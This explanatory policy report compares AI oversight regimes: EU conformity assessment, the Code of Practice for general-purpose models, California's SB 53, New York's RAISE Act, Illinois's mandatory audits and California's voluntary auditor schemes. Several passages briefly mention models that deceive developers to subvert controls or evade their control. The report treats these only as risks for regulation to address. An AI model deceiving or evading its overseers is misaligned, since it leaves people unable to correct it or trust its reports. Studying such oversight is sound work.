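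The reporting duty works best when harm is visible. If an AI component in a power network causes a blackout, other people will know, and silence from the developer would look suspicious. Discrimination in hiring may emerge only from a statistical comparison across many applicants. The developer is often well placed to run that comparison, but has little commercial reason to look for a result it would have to report.

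A substantial modification after sale triggers a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, the developer can describe planned changes in its original technical documentation. These changes do not count as substantial, so a broad plan spares the developer later assessments.

### When a notified body takes part

Some systems must undergo outside assessment. Article 43 of the Act divides the uses listed in Annex III by area and, for biometrics, by whether the developer has followed harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission may adopt where harmonised standards are lacking.

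| Type of system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III system that the developer has exempted under Article 6(3) | Nobody. The developer documents and registers the exemption. |
| Annex III system outside biometrics, such as a hiring or credit-scoring tool | The developer |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
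| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Regulated product, such as a medical device | Depends on the law for that product |

The assessment of systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III therefore never involves a notified body, however serious the possible harm. The remaining area, biometrics, includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Even there, a developer can avoid outside assessment by following the standards in full.

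Missing standards affect the two groups differently. If no standards exist when the rules take effect, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, the developer of an emotion-recognition system will have to go to a notified body, while the developer of a hiring tool will still assess its own product against general phrases such as "acceptable" risk, with no standard to define them. Developers have the most discretion when standards are missing, so an outside check would be most useful then, though one could defend the difference by pointing to the shortage of qualified assessors.

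Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can have full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body carries out its own. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the model, including its parameters. It issues a certificate if the system complies, and periodically audits the quality management system afterwards. Jacobs and colleagues find that the procedure largely mirrors Module H1.

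The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, although the Act sets rules on the body's independence. The public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body instead if police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, will use the system.

The 2026 amendments created a further exception. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises many systems whose developer built the underlying model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When one of these systems needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays for the assessment but does not choose the assessor. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes the same separation for auditors in general. The exception will apply to few systems, however,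 because most Annex III uses need no outside assessment.

### Regulated products

For AI in regulated products, the developer follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. A medical device manufacturer, for example, avoids two separate assessments of the same device. But Jacobs and colleagues, who analysed the Act before the 2026 amendments, argue that it gives too little weight to the risks that AI adds. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment. Adding AI to a product that legislators judged safe enough for self-declaration does not by itself change the product's class, even if the AI makes it more dangerous.

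The most worrying example from Jacobs and colleagues is custom-made medical software. A program that informs diagnosis or treatment can belong to the highest class of medical device if a mistake could kill the patient. Yet most custom-made devices need no third-party assessment under the medical-device rules, which rely on other safeguards, so they also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. Jacobs and colleagues also found that several of the older product procedures do not require an audit of the company's quality management system, which is central to both Annex VI and Annex VII.

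The EU has since confirmed that the high-risk label alone does not oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. If the law on a product lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards do its own assessment, it can still do so, but it must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For machinery, the EU went further by moving the rules on AI into the separate law on machines, with equivalent requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028.

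### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Its most important effect is to delay the compliance deadlines. Developers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months after the original date of 2 August 2026. The deadline for regulated products moved by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delays to late standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

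As a result, no developer has yet had to carry out internal control under the Act, and there is no record of how well it works. A developer that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027, and afterwards they will be the first to judge whether an update is significant. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

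The amendments also shortened the registration form for systems that developers have exempted under Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendments, would have abolished this registration. The legislators kept it, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Developers no longer have to summarise on the form why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is on sale, but they must still state which of the four conditions they rely on. The public will therefore be able to see that a company regards its CV tool as "preparatory" but not why, although an authority can ask for the full assessment.

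The EU eased some requirements for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, could already use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and companies with up to about 750 employees can now use it too. Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could use a simplified quality management system. The EU extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises that have no partner or linked companies. It also told authorities to consider the interests of these firms when setting penalties.

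The EU insists that the level of protection stays the same, and a start-up can run a decent test without a multinational's paperwork. But the number of people a hiring tool can harm depends on how many employers use it, and a company with 20 engineers can sell software that screens a million applicants. Since most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, the simplified forms may become the norm.

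### The developer's double role

The main objection to this arrangement is that the same company decides whether the rules apply and whether it has met them. Each decision can save it money, and if it wrongly decides that the rules don't apply, it never has to assess whether it meets them. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues had already called for stronger institutional safeguards around assessments based on internal checks. The Commission's proposal of that year made every use on the Annex III list high-risk, and the exemption that companies can grant themselves was added later. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted developers to notify a national authority when they considered a listed system harmless, and would have given the authority three months to object. The final Act instead requires developers to register the system and has no such review.

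Defenders reply that documentation exposes the developer to later checks. The developer has to commit itself in writing before it knows what will go wrong, and it cannot easily rewrite signed test reports after a scandal. An authority can compare the file with the advertising, the product's behaviour and complaints from the people it affects, so a dishonest assessment becomes evidence against the developer. A company that expects such a comparison has good reason to be careful, even if authorities examine only a small share of files. Review in advance would also take up authorities' time with thousands of harmless tools, leaving less time to investigate dangerous ones.

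This reply is persuasive when a developer admits that its system is on the Annex III list, because the developer must then either comply in full or register an exemption, so an authority knows where to look. It is weaker when a developer decides that its system is not on the list. The duties to document and register the classification apply only to listed uses, so a company that describes its hiring tool as general office software can leave no database entry and no assessment for an authority to request. The authority would have to find the product another way, such as through a complaint or a competitor's tip.

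Even a complete file does little to expose bias in an honest assessment by a developer with an interest in the result. A reviewer can spot a missing test report more easily than a risk that nobody at the company thought of, or a threshold that is lenient but well argued. An authority needs staff who can run their own tests to find such problems, and a legal requirement clear enough for it to show that the developer's judgement was wrong. The Commission's original case combined internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards, but the EU later gave delays in setting up national authorities as one of its reasons for postponing the rules.

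## The case for published self-assessment: rules for the most capable models

The EU's rules for high-risk systems assume that someone can define an acceptable hiring or credit-scoring tool. The most capable general-purpose models are harder to regulate this way, because there is no agreed test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control. The EU, California and New York have responded similarly, by having developers write their own safety frameworks, assess their models under them, and publish the results or report them to an authority. The authority can act if a developer then breaks its commitments.

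### Why developers write their own frameworks

California adopted this approach after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California Assembly analysis. Newsom then convened the experts who wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. Another Assembly analysis describes the law that followed, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

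Supporters of this approach, like supporters of NIST's framework, start from the point that the tests are immature. When companies publish their own methods, researchers can compare them and point out the weak ones, and legislators can learn which practices deserve to become law. The duty also adds little burden for the leading companies, which had already published frameworks voluntarily, but it stops them from ignoring those frameworks at will. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

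All this depends on companies publishing enough information and on readers being able to judge it. The California report recommended independent checks alongside publication for that reason. SB 53 requires companies to publish but omits most of those checks. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, leaving time for an audit industry to grow, but late amendments removed the requirement. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) list only whistleblower protections and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement.

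### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and tampering. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

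The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, turns these duties into a procedure. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

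The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the procedure. The developer first writes a framework setting out how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add at each level, and who is responsible. The developer also estimates when its models will reach the next level. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

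Next, the developer identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm. A company therefore can't leave cyber-attacks out of its assessment just because its model is good at them.

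The analysis combines tests of the model with outside information, such as records of past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Developers must test the model with tools and computing time at least equal to those of the people likely to misuse it. This rule addresses the weak testing described earlier. Under the Code, 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks.

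The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. Suppose a company sets its dangerous tier for hacking at 20 solved tasks out of 40, with a margin of five. A model that solves 17 is inside the margin, so the company cannot treat it as safely below the tier. With a margin of two, the company could. The Code lets the company choose the tasks, the tier and the margin, but requires it to justify its choices.

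If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it decides to go ahead, it sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a company described a failed hacking attempt as harmless, the AI Office might find evidence in the samples that it wasn't.

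The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. It can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The EU procedure therefore depends more on the AI Office's reading of the reports than on public criticism.

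### When outsiders must test the model

Unlike internal control for high-risk systems, the Code generally requires outside testing before release. Under Appendix 3.5, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The external evaluators must be free from the developer's control and must not depend on it financially, operationally or in their management. The Code does not specify how much paid work makes an evaluator financially dependent. The developer still chooses the evaluator, though it must explain its choice to the AI Office.

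There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and have no other known difference that would materially raise it.

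A company could hardly use this exception for a new model that clearly outperforms all its earlier ones. The exception is better suited to smaller, cheaper versions, where outside testing matters less. But the developer runs the benchmarks and judges which differences are material. The Code also permits "light-weight" benchmarks, which are more likely than thorough tests to miss a dangerous ability.

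The second exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release indefinitely, but it also gives developers less reason to help the supply of evaluators grow. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes about eight working weeks, so a company that starts late may be tempted to conclude that nobody suitable was available.

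Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the developer's own testing team, including enough time, computing power and engineering support, and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The last matters because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

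Giving an evaluator access does not guarantee that the public can check the result. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible and would itself be a safety concern. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

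### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments to the New York law replaced its 2025 text and copied much of California's wording. Both laws cover "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They place most duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

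| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public summary | Public summary |
| Outside testing before release | Required, with two exceptions | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
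| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a separate 24-hour alert if lives are in imminent danger |

A large developer in California must publish a framework describing how it defines dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses third parties, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, or substantially modifies one, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential, but they give the office some information about models that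 outsiders cannot test.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the model has done one of a few listed things, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The list omits mass manipulation, which every signatory of the EU Code must assess.

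Under the law, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, and developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an engineer's sincere belief in a test would not protect the company if the belief was unreasonable. The ban can therefore cover some assessments skewed by self-interest as well as lies. But an authority would have to show that a judgement was unreasonable, which could be difficult in a field with few settled methods.

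The penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the section on penalties mentions only large ones. In New York, the limit rises to $3 million after a first violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

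A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a developer to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate. California requires the framework to cover certain topics but sets no minimum standard for how it covers them, whereas the EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. A company in California can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It could therefore relax a limit, release a model, and explain the change a few weeks later. Supporters can fairly reply that companies can no longer make such changes without disclosing them.

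Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the original for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but the public has to rely on the developer's description.

New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company, and must renew the statement every two years. These filings should at least give the office a list of the companies that consider themselves covered.

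### Checks inside the company

Much of a developer's assessment never leaves the building, so these rules also try to make employees check one another. The EU Code goes furthest. A company meets its measure on responsibilities if it divides them among four parts of the organisation:

- Executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so and has no responsibility for research or products.
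- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, reports to the board on whether the whole process is adequate.
- A board committee or another independent body oversees it all.

A head of product may want to release a model in June when the chief risk officer thinks the hacking tests need another month. If the risk officer reported to the head of product, the objection might go no further. Under the Code, the risk officer has a separate position among the executives, and internal audit can tell the board if managers overrule such objections too often. Article 17 of the AI Act does not require developers of high-risk systems to separate these roles.

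The separation weakens the influence of product deadlines more than the influence of the company's share price, because the risk officer, the auditor and the board members may all hold shares. The Code lists incentives that encourage unbiased assessment as an example of a healthy "risk culture", but does not forbid paying risk staff in equity. California requires a developer's framework to describe internal governance but does not prescribe a structure.

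Whistleblower protection matters more under these laws than under most, because the people who ran a secret test may be the only ones who can tell that a statement about it is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

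These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that managers have deleted a test result must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not necessarily warnings about dangers that break no law. New York's final act left out both whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

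The EU Code lists non-retaliation among its signs of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

### Who counts the computing operations

These duties apply only once a developer's model crosses a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The developer calculates this number itself. A common rule of thumb for the main training run is to multiply the number of the model's weights in active use by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion such weights and 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold.

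Whether a law applies can therefore depend on which computation it counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. If reinforcement learning added another 5 per cent to the computation in this example, the model would become a frontier model. The recitals of the EU AI Act also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, such as text that a larger model writes to train a smaller one. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a developer might leave out the computation used to generate it, even though a smaller model can acquire much of its ability from such data.

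In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. California has no equivalent power. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million.

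The difference became important in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the company's remark that many "used considerably less" and reports its clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's count therefore covers the main stages of training that California counts.

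Most of those models would probably still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Anthropic has also signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model above the threshold that it sells in the EU.

In California, the compute threshold's effect depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to a particular model. Training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks its largest models probably qualify. But the framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal use are compulsory only for frontier models. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving other models but does not require it. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without publishing the assessments required for a weaker model trained with more compute. New York uses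 the same threshold, so it will probably have the same gap from January.

The whistleblower rules are an exception because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", a broad category with no compute threshold. SB 53 would protect a risk assessor at Anthropic who warned the attorney general about a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the company would not have to publish anything about that model. Like the publication rules, the whistleblower rules don't cover a developer that has never trained or begun training a model above that threshold.

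Outsiders would struggle to discover such gaps. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the notable AI models in a leading database had no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When a developer publishes no figure, researchers may have to estimate compute from details such as the hardware used and the length of training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The public learned this because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and the disclosure also advertised how efficiently the company trains its models.

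McCandlish also argued that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have made the incident reportable in California. SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

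Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. It expects the change to cover more of its own models, perhaps more than those of most rivals. But the chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter, who wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. A revenue test like California's would limit the number of companies covered, but it would exempt a small company with an unusually efficient and dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future.

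California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. A threshold based on capabilities, which McCandlish wants regulators to consider alongside compute, would match the danger more closely. But it would be harder for a company to predict before training, and unless someone else ran the tests, whether the law applied would depend on the developer's own assessment.

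## The case for independent auditors

An outside auditor could check a developer's judgement against evidence that the company will not publish, such as training records, full test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot replace such audits. Developers have good reason to keep some evidence secret, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards would help people defeat them. Much of the remaining evidence means little to non-specialists. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by examining a company's books in private and publishing an opinion on them.

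Auditors may also notice things that a developer's own staff miss. People who work closely together tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, while an auditor who visits several companies can tell when one has fallen behind the others. Customers such as hospitals and banks could also rely on one audit instead of each investigating the developer. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, and buyers struggle to tell them apart. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

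### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want audits for developers of general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability tests. This could include an efficient model trained with less compute than the thresholds in California and New York law. The proposal leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, because they raise different problems of access and control.

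In these audits, the auditor would verify the company's own claims, such as its figure for training compute. The auditor would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against its safety policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyber-attacks
- unintended behaviour, from buggy code to pursuit of the wrong goal
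- theft of the model or of users' data, or tampering with them
- social harms that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Auditors would examine the company as a whole as well as its models. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request for help with an attack. Those refusals are weak evidence about the company's overall risk if employees use a version without safeguards, or if a thief could easily copy the weights. Auditors would therefore need access to the model, staff, governance records and information about how the company allocates its computing power. They would also define their own metrics where necessary, which would make it harder for a developer to get a good result by choosing an easy test. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not dictate its conclusions.

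An accurate report can go out of date quickly. Fathom, a non-profit that supported California's SB 813, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as governance, do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change from day to day.

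### The four assurance levels

An auditor can accept most of what a company says or verify most of it independently. One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report can tell how much the auditor checked.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Mainly what that system can do and how it behaves | Frontier AI in general, as a starting point |
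| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including evidence about the whole organisation | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its own statements | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | More than at AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | No one yet, because it is not feasible |
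| AAL-4 | The same range, with continuous checks that can withstand attempts at deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No one yet, though some future systems may merit it |

For example, if a company reports how much compute it used for training, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the figure after checking the arithmetic. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the figure with internal records and interview the engineers who ran the training. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the records were complete, to rule out a hidden training run.

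AAL-1 matches the best current practice, so the immediate proposal is modest. But an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the developer for information, and a developer with a conflict of interest can influence the result through the information it provides. AAL-2 does more to address this problem. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilot projects that might make the two highest levels practical.

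### Illinois's annual audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers large frontier developers, defined by the same compute and revenue thresholds as in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets those thresholds, whichever is later. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

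The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release new frontier models, and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checks each year whether each developer has complied.

Many of the audit criteria therefore come from the developer. If a company's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 20 out of 40 hacking tasks, the auditor can report that the company released a model without those safeguards even though it solved 22. But the auditor does not have to consider whether the company should have set the limit at 10. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare the company's practices with those of the industry, which might expose a lenient limit.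 The Illinois audit also has the same gap that California's compute threshold leaves.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict the auditor's notes and copies.

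In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do the job. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act lets the developer keep the permitted redactions even if these authorities ask for the report. A separate clause protects any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some.

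A company can release a model despite an unfavorable audit report, and it does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But breaking its own framework violates the act, so the report can help the attorney general bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that refused to hire an auditor would face the same maximum penalties, and a thorough audit might cost more than the penalty for a first violation.

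### California's voluntary system

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, do not require anyone to undergo an audit. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this expressly. AB 1405 regulates auditors, not the developers that might hire them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

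Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

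Under AB 1405, a company that wants a covered audit chooses its auditor and can pay it reasonable compensation. The auditor gives the company a report that lists any deficiencies, possible remedies, and anything within the audit's scope that it could not examine. AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish the report and sets no penalty for a bad result, although the problems in the report might violate another law. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the attorney general and can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

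SB 813 creates an official status for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law calls them independent verification organisations. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and application process. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and the agency considers their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the companies it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. It must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but not on how individual developers performed. If an organisation misrepresents its work or has a conflict that impairs its independence, the agency can consider suspending or ending its designation.

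The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes this as a "voluntary flexible framework". An early version of the bill would have given developers more reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had exercised reasonable care if its model was certified when someone suffered harm. The injured person could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption. Under the final law, an audit under a standard identified by the state is merely relevant to such a lawsuit, not conclusive. Developers therefore have less to gain from an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor to get legal protection.

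### How the independence rules differ

All these laws allow developers to pay their auditors, so the rules on other ties between them matter a great deal. Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for notified bodies, the organisations that assess some high-risk systems. The table compares Article 31 with the two state laws that have detailed audit rules.

| | EU AI Act, Article 31 | Illinois | California, AB 1405 |
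|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and equity | The notified body must be independent of the developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system. There is no separate rule on shares. | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. | The auditor may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. |
| Consulting | The body may not provide consultancy that might conflict with its independent judgement. | No specific rule | The auditor may not evaluate its own work. |
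| Moving from developer to auditor | No fixed waiting period | No waiting period | 12 months for people whose job gave them a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Moving from auditor to developer | No fixed waiting period | No waiting period | Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. |
| Disclosure | The body must document how it protects its impartiality. | The audit report must include the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. | The audit report does not have to list conflicts of interest. |

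AEF-1, the voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, relies more on disclosure. The case of the METR assessor who discussed a job with Anthropic shows how much the choice of rules can matter. Under AB 1405, the assessor would have had to end the talks or leave the audit. In Illinois, the assessor could have continued with both, but the auditor would probably have had to disclose the conflict in its report. Article 31 bars assessment staff from activities that might conflict with their independence, which could well include such talks. AEF-1's question on employment did not cover job talks.

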